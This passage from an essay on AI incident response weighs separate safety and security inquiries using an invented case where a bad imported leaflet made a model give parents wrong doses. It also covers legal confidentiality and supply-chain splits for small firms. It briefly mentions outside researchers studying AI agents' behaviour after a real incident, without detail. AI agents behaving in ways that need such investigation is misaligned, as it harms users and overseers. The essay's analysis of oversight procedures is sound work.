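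If the company had acted on its first theory and just restored the old model, parents would have gone on getting the wrong dose. If it had run only a security response, it would have restored the leaflet, changed the password and found no intruder. The import would have stopped until somebody gave the program the new password, and then the error would have come back. A secret investigation of the pharmacist would also have made it less likely that anyone asked her colleagues about the account.

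The security team did spend two days looking for an intruder who didn't exist. If there had been one, the first six hours under the safety lead might have given them time to hide. Because the case is invented, it is also an easy test of the procedure. The two leads accept the evidence and the executive is willing to move priority twice, whereas in 1996 the two agencies were still at odds months after the wreckage had come ashore.

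### Time, lawyers and small companies

Running two inquiries takes time when a company has little to spare. Both teams will want the same few engineers on the first day, and the larger team will usually get them. Sharing evidence avoids some duplicated work, and the safety inquiry can start with one person, as long as that person has the authority to object to a restart. But a thorough search for causes in a model's training may take months, and few companies will keep a product switched off that long, so they will often have to restart after testing the behaviour, without a full explanation.

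Lawyers are a harder problem because they have sound reasons to prefer the more secret process. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement that can help keep findings out of court. It also let METR and Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour and publish a report. This is a workable way to run a confidential inquiry beside a public one, but California's use of those disclosures in its lawsuit gives other companies' lawyers a reason to advise silence. A company can make silence more awkward by committing, before any incident, to a publication date.

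Small companies cannot staff two teams. Gekker and colleagues suggest dividing the work along the supply chain, so that a company using a model disables the affected application and contacts the provider, while the provider isolates, restores or retrains the model. A dentist's office with an AI receptionist would need an off switch, saved logs, a contact at the provider, and one person who can decide to use the switch. This is realistic and better than a long plan nobody has read. Dividing the work this way would be a poor fit for a fault like the pharmacy's, because the provider would have found nothing wrong with its model and could not have seen the program that imported the leaflets.
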